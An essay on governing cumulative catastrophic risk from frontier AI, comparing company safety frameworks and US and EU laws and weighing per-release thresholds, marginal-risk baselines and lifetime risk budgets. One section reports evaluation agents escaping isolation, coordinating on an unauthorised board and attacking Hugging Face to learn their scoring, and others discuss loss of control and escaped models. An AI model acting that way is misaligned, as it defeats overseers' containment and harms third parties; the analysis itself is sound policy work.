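The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. For each, it defines High and Critical levels, which OpenAI later used to rate GPT-6.2 Astra. A model at High needs safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

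An assessment under that version begins with a new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold and that existing safeguards do not already address. Such deployments include important agents that OpenAI uses only internally and significant changes to how an old model is made available, such as a release of its weights. The framework therefore partly avoids having to define a release, because a developer who adds new tools to an old model may have to assess it again. But each assessment still concerns one deployment, so ten changes that each leave the existing safeguards adequate would all go ahead, however much risk they added in total.

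The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The company sets alert thresholds in its tests somewhat below these levels, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches them. Before launching a model externally that has reached a critical level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

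Both frameworks cover models used inside the company and models already released, but neither requires the company to record how much risk it has taken with earlier models.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act places its duties on the provider of a model, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets out how a provider can meet them. A provider that signs the safety chapter adopts a company-wide framework. Before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, it assesses the model and submits a report to the EU's AI Office. It keeps assessing the model through its life, and generally updates the report at least every six months if the model is among the provider's most capable. The provider defines tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. It may include risk estimates in these tiers, but the Code does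 not require it to add up the risks of successive models.

California's SB 53 (2025) applies its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and review it every year. By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

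The quarterly summaries extend SB 53 beyond a check at release. But the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can comply every quarter while the cumulative chance of such an incident keeps rising.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's approach. Both laws require a company-wide framework and disclosures about individual models, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

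| Framework or law | What starts an assessment | Where the duties lie |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A notably more capable model, or six months of improvements | Each model |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every three to six months, plus significantly more capable models | The company's current models together, with separate analyses of some |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new or changed deployment that could reach a threshold | Each deployment, including some internal ones |
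| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Tests of whether a model is approaching a critical level | Each model |
| EU Code of Practice | Plans to market a model, then regular updates | The provider, for each model |
| SB 53 | Deployment of a new or modified model, and quarterly for internal use | The company, with reports on each model |
| RAISE Act | Deployment of a new or modified model | The company, with reports on each model |

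All these laws bind companies, but mostly require them to assess individual models. The federal law that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June has the same structure. It would place obligations on developers, and its coverage would depend on a model's capabilities and on thresholds for revenue and spending. Several other proposals would regulate the company as a whole, which would make it easier to set a limit on total risk.

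### Reasons for assessing each model separately

An evaluator can give a model a hacking task or a question about pathogens and score the result, but cannot do the same to a planned series of models. Tests of dangerous ability therefore start with individual models. This doesn't explain why frameworks should assess only one model at a time, since a lifetime budget also needs an estimate for each model.

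Testing each model separately also suits some dangers better than others. The ability to help with a weapon belongs to a particular model, whereas faster research may come from several models that a company uses together, along with its staff and computing power. Anthropic's doubling test accounts for this by comparing generations. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic also allows that one analysis might cover a broad category of models rather than a single release.

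Release is a practical time to assess risk because it is a clear decision. The company knows when it will happen, someone has to approve it, and it is hard to undo once outsiders have the weights. A regulator can also see a release, but may never learn about a training run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that Anthropic had long supported risk assessment requirements for commercially released models.

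But a clear date alone does not make a check effective. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a US proposal built around a mandatory evaluation by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The Center could not block deployment, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. The Institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the Center's capacity, in staff and tools, to keep up with every frontier release. A lifetime budget would need the same capacity and also a permanent record, so this objection applies to it too.

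Companies also make clear decisions other than release, such as starting a training run, giving a model access to their internal systems and letting it work on its successor. The start of a training run may even be easier to identify than a release, which a developer can divide into stages.

Product law is a familiar precedent for assessing one model at a time. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei compares AI models with aircraft, which must pass technical inspections by the US Federal Aviation Administration before they ship. Regulators already know how to run this kind of system, and companies know what they must show before they can sell.

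The comparison is weaker when the harm is a catastrophe. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people, but aviation continues, and investigators use what they learn to make later flights safer. Regulators can therefore accept a low accident rate and expect some accidents over the years. If a single accident could end the enterprise, the probability that one ever happens matters more than the rate. Inspection before sale also assumes that a product does little harm while it is still in the factory, which may not be true of AI.

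Poorly defined risk tolerances are a more serious obstacle. Researchers scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. A company that has not decided how much risk it will accept from one model has no starting point for limiting the total risk from all its models. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, and that it prefers to require a strong argument for safety.

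This explains why developers use capability thresholds, but it is a poor argument for choosing a per-release risk threshold over a lifetime budget, because both require a probability for each model. Whether adding those probabilities together makes the errors in the estimates worse is a separate question.

Capability thresholds also encourage developers to assess one model at a time, because a model is either below a threshold or not, and those results can't be added across models. Under this rule, ten models below the threshold for biological weapons are as acceptable as one, even if each carries a small chance that the tests missed something. If a developer stated each model's risk as a probability, the accumulated risk would be visible, because probabilities can be added, at least approximately.

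Finally, no institution is responsible for the whole trajectory. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for the 2026 rewrite, since the overall risk depends on several developers and the company cannot control it alone. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. This is a strong objection to a budget for the entire industry, which no single company could enforce, but a much weaker objection to a company tracking the cumulative risk of its own models. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer already approve each Risk Report and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. That report could include a cumulative estimate.

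### What a check at release misses

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. It reported that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation scored them.

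The attack was not a catastrophe in the sense used here, but it happened during the kind of testing used to decide whether to release a model. A rule that counts risk only from release would leave out the risk from testing, and a rule that required more testing before release could increase that risk if the testing environment were insecure. Model evaluations therefore need their own safety assessment.

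Suppose a developer trains and tests ten models and releases four. Testing each model carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and each release adds a further 0.5%. Each release would pass a threshold of 0.5%, but the combined risk of all four is 2.0%. Testing all ten models brings the total to 3.0%. Counting only the releases therefore misses a third of the total risk, most of which comes from testing the six unreleased models.

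GPT-6.1 Astra was such a model. OpenAI held it back, so in one respect the check at release worked. But OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model is the network produced by the first and largest stage of training, before the developer shapes its behaviour in detail. OpenAI had already taken whatever risk came with creating and testing it, and could still build other models from it.

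If a later model came from the same base and passed its own assessment, a per-release threshold would let the developer release it without accounting for the earlier model that failed. A lifetime budget would count the risk from the earlier model's training, testing and any internal use. It would not need to count the base model's creation twice, but it would count the later model's further training and any new danger it introduced. Holding a model back would still save the part of the budget that its release would have used.

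Internal models can also be in heavy use for months without any release decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The models behind it were unreleased and codenamed Model 2 (training finished in July), Model 3 (between August and September) and Model 4 (between September and October).

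Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often judge their own productivity poorly, so it is weaker evidence than the benchmark trend. METR also warned that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the findings suggest that a check on the latest released model would have missed the models that were changing the pace of development, which were already in use inside the company.

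Anthropic's current policy covers the risks of internal models better than a release rule would, because it requires an analysis within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. But the 30 days start only when the company makes that finding. New models finish training every month or two, so the next one could be nearly ready by the time the analysis appears.

Amodei's proposals from the end of November would move the check earlier. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait after training ends. Either wait would give evaluators some time before a model began to influence its successors. A 14-day wait for each of three models adds up to six weeks, after which all three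 could be used for research. The longer wait would slow a series like Anthropic's much more, since the next model could finish training before its predecessor could be used for research.

Another of Amodei's proposed rules comes closer to governing the trajectory. It would let regulators block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A company could satisfy this rule indefinitely by improving its safeguards just enough to hold the hazard constant, but the cumulative risk would still grow.

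## How comparing each model with existing ones lets total risk grow

A developer can limit a model's absolute risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, or its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. Suppose that terrorists with access to a new model would have a 3% chance each year of causing a pandemic. The chance would be 1% with only the technology of 2023, 2.6% with the developer's previous model, and 2.9% with the best model a competitor already sells. The new model's marginal risk is 2, 0.4 or 0.1 percentage points, depending on the baseline. A marginal risk limit of 0.5 points would block the release under the first baseline and allow it under the other two.

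Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explain that catastrophes are rare and leave little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. A comparison can be informative even when both totals are uncertain. For example, a developer could give two groups the same laboratory-planning task, let one use the model and the other only a search engine, and compare the results.

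Koessler and colleagues think that a limit on marginal risk usually suits dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, better than dangers that AI creates, such as an AI system acting against its developers. They would state the increase in percentage points, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They are also unsure whether the baseline should include the company's own existing systems or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own systems, each release makes the next one look safer.

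### Ten models that each add 0.4 points

Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe could not happen without AI, and a developer will release a model only if it raises the yearly risk of that catastrophe by no more than 0.5 percentage points over the previous model. The developer builds ten models, and each adds 0.4 points.

| Model | Risk added to the previous model | Absolute risk per year | Within a 0.5% limit on absolute risk? |
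|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points | 0.4% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.4 points | 0.8% | No |
| 5 | 0.4 points | 2.0% | No |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 4.0% | No |

All ten models pass the developer's test, but the tenth poses eight times the risk that an absolute limit of the same size would allow. The Frontier Model Forum calls this pattern "risk creep".

The cumulative probability grows faster still. If each model is in use for a year before the next replaces it, the chance of a catastrophe over the ten years is about 20%, compared with at most 4.9% if each model stayed within an absolute limit of 0.5% a year. A second decade at the same pace would bring the total under the marginal test to about 58%. With a per-release threshold on absolute risk, the total still grows, but only in proportion to time, because the yearly risk stays steady. Under the marginal test, the yearly risk also rises with each model.

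Splitting a release into stages can defeat this kind of comparison, as it can a per-release threshold, because each stage becomes the baseline for the next. The baseline also moves faster when there are more developers. If five companies take turns releasing one model each per year, and each model is 0.4 points riskier than the best one available, the yearly risk rises by 2 points every year.

Comparing new systems with existing ones does not have to let risk drift upwards. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the best existing ones. This rule also uses a moving baseline, but it allows no increase, so the risk cannot drift upwards. Drift happens when a rule allows a small increase each time and then includes it in the next baseline.

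A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, also prevents the drift. But the Frontier Model Forum says that threats change over the years for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company that held to an old standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. The comparison would also become harder, since by 2030 few people could say with confidence how dangerous a world without modern AI would have been.

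### The baselines that companies use

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, describes two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming technology from 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the models already available that do most to enable harm. The paper reviews developers' safety frameworks and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. It warns that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

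The paper recommends that developers name the baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Naming the baseline would at least let readers compare companies' claims. Only the third recommendation would limit risk, and to follow it a developer has to decide in absolute terms how much total risk is unacceptable, which marginal assessment lets companies avoid doing.

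Some companies use both baselines at different stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic measured a model's dangerous abilities against a fixed 2023 baseline, but its 2025 policy allowed it to consider other developers' conduct when deciding which safeguards to require. Ziosi and colleagues add that some developers use human performance as the baseline. Readers therefore need to know which baseline a company used to interpret its claim that a model adds little risk.

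### Clauses about competitors

Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The passages they quote differ a good deal.

| Company | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | A developer that has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards it requires |
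| OpenAI | A developer whose model is rated High or Critical and lacks comparable safeguards | The safeguards it requires for that kind of risk |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | Its recommended level of security |
| Meta | What could happen without this particular model | Whether the model counts as critical |
| Microsoft | Available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download | Its judgement of the model's abilities |
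| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, which may include other models | Whether the model reaches a capability threshold |

Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to use a comparison with existing models to justify weaker safeguards, even after accepting that their own model could be dangerous. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. This may be harder for outsiders to notice, because the company never has to announce that it is lowering a standard. Meta's version is the most permissive if read literally. A model is critical only if the harmful scenario would not occur without it, so two equally dangerous models from different companies could each escape the label because the other exists. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

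Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened this clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their own versions in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April.

OpenAI attached the strictest conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, announce its adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause still drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free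 Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may change.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a line from its safety framework that made its use of its own protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the new version formally allowed the company to justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors, and lowered the company's score for defining risk tolerance.

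### What a company would have to know

To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish that a competitor's model has passed a capability threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues think companies could easily get all three wrong.

Companies struggle to judge the risks of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company has less information about a competitor's model, mostly published test results that may exaggerate what the model can do. The competitor may also keep some of its safeguards secret. A company that overrates a competitor's model and underrates the competitor's safeguards will conclude that it can safely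 relax its own safeguards, and commercial pressure encourages both errors.

Even perfect information would not stop standards from slipping. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which one careless developer sets the baseline and others lower their safeguards at the same time to stay competitive. OpenAI has promised to remain more protective than that developer, but it could keep this promise with safeguards that are only slightly stronger. Standards may also decline slowly, as several companies make decisions that each add little risk.

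Governments have not settled whether companies may rely on such comparisons. Williams and colleagues read the EU's Code of Practice as allowing a company to compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to secure it against theft. They find it less clear whether a company may use competitors as a baseline for safeguards against misuse or loss of control. They also think a company could face legal liability if it recognised a risk, installed safeguards and later weakened them because a competitor had none, since it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

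The brief proposes no alternative rule. It calls for more scrutiny, analysis and public discussion before anyone accepts the practice as normal, and leaves possible remedies for companies and governments to later briefs.

### Anthropic's current approach

In its 2026 rewrite of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic removed its competitor clause and its general promise to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable whatever others did. Competitors now affect more of the policy. Anthropic explains that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

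In its new policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its models' low marginal risk, its Risk Report must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. The report must explain the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and press for regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, which they otherwise only receive.

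GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says this lets the company signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even as it continues. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, but only if it lowered its safeguards because of another developer. Neither disclosure nor approval caps the risk, so the board and the trust could approve ten reports in a row, each accurately stating a higher absolute risk than the last. Anthropic itself also judges whether the marginal argument played a major role.

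Anthropic also uses competitors as a reason to raise its standards. It must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay development until it does, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. This would reverse the race to the bottom, but the duty would be suspended if even one of these competitors were careless.

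### When the marginal argument is sound

Suppose a company has published the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Anyone can copy the model, so nobody can recall it. If a second company withholds an equally capable model, it may prevent no attacks, because a terrorist can use the first one. It would also deny its customers whatever medical research the model could have supported. An absolute threshold would block the second model anyway, for little or no gain in safety.

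This argument holds only if attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions to some degree. Attackers may know only the most famous models, and a model with published weights can be hard to run. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths may do more harm together than either alone. The comparison is also weaker when the competitor's model is available only through its own service, because the competitor could later withdraw it or improve its safeguards.

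The argument also treats other companies' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If competitors would release their models regardless, those risks are unavoidable, and a company that holds back gives up influence and income without reducing them. But if companies respond to one another's releases, each release makes the next more likely, and the risk is partly avoidable. Koessler and colleagues foresee a situation in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

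Other industries seldom accept such reasoning when lives are at stake. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They name a partial exception in biological research, where one more laboratory working with a virus that others already study may seem to add fairly little risk. But those laboratories, unlike AI developers, are strictly regulated.

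Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have developed cancer without its asbestos, yet in some jurisdictions all five would be liable. Similarly, if two companies release equally dangerous AI models, and the risk is 2% whether one or both are available, each model's marginal risk is zero. Withdrawing both would remove the 2% risk.

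Even with only a handful of frontier developers, the share of the total risk that each company adds can be small. Suppose that three companies each have an independent 50% chance of building an AI powerful enough to take control from people, that the first such AI decides the outcome, and that it has a 20% chance of turning against its developers. The risk of catastrophe is 10% with one company, 15% with two and 17.5% with three. Each of the three could truthfully say that its withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.5 points. These reductions add up to 7.5 points, so the companies' figures leave out the other 10.

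The small figure is right for a company that decides alone and cannot influence the others, but not for a regulator or for companies that can make an agreement, because they can change what all three do at once.

Many people at AI companies would give a different justification, which is that their company makes a good outcome more likely, for example by doing safety research at the frontier or by keeping a less careful competitor from leading. If they are right, the company reduces risk on net. This is a stronger claim than that the company adds only a little risk, and it needs its own evidence. It also doesn't justify a rule that lets every company proceed if it adds only a little risk, since not every company can be more careful than its competitors.

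### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The marginal argument works best for misuse, because an attacker needs only one good enough model and a second may change little. It works much less well for accidents. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model that harms users' mental health or gives bad medical advice. If another company lowers its safeguards, more people are exposed and harmed.

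The argument is weakest for loss of control, because a competitor's escaped model does not make a company's own model any less likely to escape. If three companies each have an independent 1% chance of catastrophically losing control of a model, the total risk is 2.97%. Each company adds 0.98 percentage points to the risk from the other two, so its marginal risk is almost the same as its absolute risk. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies and become harder to control, which would push the total above what the separate risks imply. Marginal risk falls further below absolute risk when companies share a flawed training method, or when the risk is as large as in the earlier example of three companies.

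A company with a lifetime risk budget for its own models could therefore reasonably count only the added risk from some kinds of misuse, provided it had good evidence that attackers already had an equivalent model. For loss of control, it would have to count nearly all the risk. A regulator responsible for the whole industry would need the absolute total for both misuse and loss of control, however it divided that total between companies.

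## Whether risk already taken should count against the next release

Under a lifetime budget, a developer has to deduct the risk of its earlier releases before it decides on the next one. Critics can object that this is a mistake, like sitting through a bad film because one has already paid for the ticket. Economists call an expense that nobody can recover a sunk cost, and advise ignoring it. Applied to AI releases, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

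1. A choice should depend only on what it can still change.
2. Nobody can change a risk that the world has already taken and survived.
3. So the risk from past releases should not affect the decision on the next one.

Suppose developers A and B have finished identical new models, with the same safeguards, the same benefits and the same 1.5% risk of catastrophe. A's earlier releases carried a total risk of 4%, while B has never released anything. If each developer has a 5% budget, B may release its model but A may not, because A's total would reach 5.4%. Yet the public would face the same danger and gain the same benefits from either model, so a regulator who thinks B's model is worth the risk seems to have no reason to stop A's.

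The second premise applies only to danger that is over. Customers may still be using A's earlier models, thieves may have copied one, or one may have sabotaged the training of its successor without anyone noticing. These past events create future dangers, so even someone who considers only future risk would count them. A's safe record may also count in its favour, as evidence that its methods work. The two developers are alike only if the 1.5% already reflects all of this. The objection then concludes that whatever part of the 4% has passed should count for nothing.

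The first premise is more plausible for consequences than for obligations. If A had promised the public that the total risk from its models would never exceed 5%, the next release would break that promise, even though A cannot change its past releases. A defender of the objection can accept that A should keep such a promise and reply that this gives no reason to make one. Supporters of a budget therefore have to explain why anyone should set a limit on total risk.

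### Choosing the total before the first release

Before the first release, no risk has been taken, so the second premise excludes nothing and a regulator can compare whole series of releases. It might judge that five releases at 1% risk each, or 4.9% in total, are worth their benefits, but that twenty, or 18.2% in total, are not. It therefore sets a 5% budget. After five safe releases, the developer applies to make a sixth with the same benefit and the same 1% risk as the first. If the regulator now ignores past risk, the sixth looks as good as the first did, and the twentieth will too, so the original decision to stop at five would never have any effect.

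Supporters of a budget reply that the total is a policy for the whole series, which the regulator applies to each release without making a new calculation. That leaves open why a sensible regulator would approve five releases but not twenty if each offers the same gain for the same risk.

*Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), by the economist Paul Samuelson, examines a related question about gambling. Samuelson offered his lunch companions a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. He would come out ahead if he won at least 34 of them, which has a probability above 99%.

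Samuelson proved that refusing a single bet but accepting a series of 100 such bets is inconsistent for someone who maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. That person should refuse the hundredth bet, whatever happened in the first 99. This leaves a series of 99 bets, and the same reasoning rules out the last of those, and so on back to the first.

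The theorem shows that a long series of bad risks does not average out into a good one. Such averaging is even less plausible for AI releases than for coin tosses. More tosses make an overall loss less likely because a gambler can win back earlier losses, but more releases make a catastrophe more likely.

Supporters of a budget need to show that a series of releases can be unacceptable even when each release is acceptable. Samuelson's reasoning counts against this. He notes that his theorem "goes nicely into reverse" for bets small enough to be worth taking. If each release is worth its risk at every stage the series could reach, the whole series is too, and a large total risk is no reason to stop.

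But a release may be worth its risk at one stage and not at a later one. Suppose the world is worth V without any releases, each release adds a benefit b, and a catastrophe destroys everything, including the benefits of earlier releases. After k safe releases, another with risk p is worth making if

(1 − p)(V + kb + b) > V + kb,

which simplifies to k < (1 − p)/p − V/b.

If each release carries a 1% risk, (1 − p)/p is 99. If the world is worth 90 times what one release adds, the developer should make nine releases and then stop, at a total risk of 8.6%. If it is worth 50 times as much, the developer should make 49, at a total risk of 38.9%. If it is worth 99 times as much or more, the developer should make none.

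The developer in this example stops because each success leaves the world with more to lose, not because of the risk it has already taken. If the first nine releases had been completely safe, the case for a tenth at 1% would be just as weak. Someone who accepts expected utility as the standard might still use a risk budget as a rough guide to when to stop, but would not regard past risk as a reason in itself.

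Samuelson also warns that an insurer doubles its possible losses when it covers twice as many ships. It protects its owners by dividing the same ships among more of them, and the colleague should likewise have asked for a hundred bets that each risked $1 to win $2. AI developers cannot protect people from a catastrophe this way, because the loss would fall on everyone, however many companies shared ownership of the model.

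### A series of choices that each look acceptable

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn describes a person wearing a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up is too small to feel and earns the person $10,000, but the person can never turn the device back down. Taking the next step always seems sensible, yet at the highest settings the person is in agony and would return all the money to be back at zero.

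According to White (2017), the most common solution is for the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point at the outset and keep to it. A lifetime risk budget is a plan of this kind. White considers the solution incomplete because its supporters disagree about what makes a plan reasonable and about why the self-torturer should not abandon it, when one more step would still bring money without any noticeable increase in pain. A regulator would face the same difficulty in explaining why a developer whose lifetime risk has reached 5% may not go to 5.1%.

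Other philosophers think the self-torturer has miscounted. *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter of *Paradox Lost*, argues that an increase in pain can be real without being noticeable, and can outweigh a noticeable benefit. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy support a similar view with a modified experiment, in which the self-torturer tries the settings in various orders and describes the pain each time. The self-torturer might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time. This difference is evidence of more pain, so the self-torturer can weigh the added pain against the money and find a point at which another step is no longer worthwhile.

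If this is right, judging each step carefully is enough, without a separate limit on the total. For AI, this would mean giving a 0.1% risk of catastrophe its full weight at each release and never rounding it down to zero.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply with the example of a smoker. Many smokers think a lifetime of cigarettes is not worth the disease it often causes, but they still prefer to smoke the next one. If each cigarette damages the lungs a little, the Arntzenius and McCarthy solution may work, because the smoker can find a point at which the damage outweighs the pleasure. But if each cigarette instead has a small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation, every cigarette offers the same pleasure and the same risk, so the smoker has no more reason to stop at the ten-thousandth than at the first.

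AI releases can follow either pattern. When each model raises the standing yearly risk a little above the last, as it can under marginal comparisons, the danger accumulates like pain or lung damage. The self-torturer at setting 700 still feels the effect of all 700 steps, so the earlier steps matter when deciding on the next, even to a critic who looks only forward. When each release instead adds a separate, one-time risk, the developer is in the position of the second smoker. A budget is harder to justify in this case because the risks the developer has already survived have no lasting effect.

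Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution relies on what they call vague projects, aims that nobody completes at any definite moment. Staying healthy is one such project. No single cigarette ruins it, but a person who has this aim and smokes every cigarette on offer fails to take the means to achieve it. Portmore reaches a related conclusion by another route in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* He argues that even if taking another step always satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than stopping, it is sometimes not what the self-torturer ought to do.

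These arguments make it reasonable to judge a series as a whole, even when no single step is clearly the mistake. However, they do not determine how large a risk budget should be. A vague project has no exact point of failure, so a 5% budget would be partly a convention that a regulator adopts because some definite limit is better than none. The arguments also do not show that preferences like the smoker's are a good model for public policy. A critic could answer that a government with such preferences should revise them.

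A cap also has the more practical use of limiting the damage when someone misjudges the risk of each release. Suppose every release carries a true risk of 1%, but the developer, which wants to go ahead, estimates it at 0.4%. Every release passes a 0.5% threshold, and after fifty of them the true total is 39.5%. Under a 5% budget, the developer would have to stop after twelve releases even by its own estimates, when the true total would be 11.4%. The budget still limits the total risk, though at more than twice the intended level. A critic who thinks only future risk should count can accept this defence, because it concerns future errors and gives no weight of its own to risk already survived.

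### Risks small enough to ignore

Some regulators and risk analysts ignore risks below a certain size, calling them *de minimis*. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that this practice fails whether officials apply it to small groups or to everyone.

Suppose a chemical gives each person who encounters it a one-in-a-million chance of death, and ten million people encounter it. About ten will die, and at least one almost certainly will. If those people are split into a hundred districts of 100,000, the chance that nobody dies in a given district is about 90%, so each district's officials might reasonably think that the chemical will make no difference there. Lundgren and Stefánsson assume that a death that is certain to happen cannot be negligible, so they favour judging the risk across the whole population and over time. But a regulator would then have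 to consider every risk that people will face in the long run, including those from chemicals that nobody has yet introduced, which no real regulator can do.

A per-release threshold faces the first half of this dilemma if its users treat every model below it as safe. A lifetime budget faces the second half because its holder has to consider models that do not yet exist. Lundgren and Stefánsson do not say which half is worse, but they conclude that nobody should use a cut-off for ignoring risks. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), they defended the dilemma against Terje Aven and Seif, who find the de minimis principle useful.

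Their conclusion applies to a developer that stops thinking about risk once a model meets the threshold. It does not count against every threshold, because they set aside the question of which risks to accept. A developer that estimates a 0.08% risk, compares it with the benefits and decides to go ahead is accepting the risk, not ignoring it, just as a patient may accept a high risk of side effects from a medicine because it does so much good.

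Another of their examples applies to both rules. Two playground paints are identical, except that one contains a chemical that very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. The paint without the chemical is clearly better, but anyone who ignores tiny risks has to call the two equally good. Similarly, a developer should add a safeguard that has no downside, even if its model is already below the per-release threshold or the developer is well within its lifetime risk budget.

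### A budget for humanity's whole future

The philosopher Toby Ord comes closest to recommending a lifetime budget. In *The Precipice* (2020), which the EA Forum post *what is existential security* quotes at length, he says humanity should set "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and treat it as a non-renewable resource. The budget is for existential risk, meaning risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

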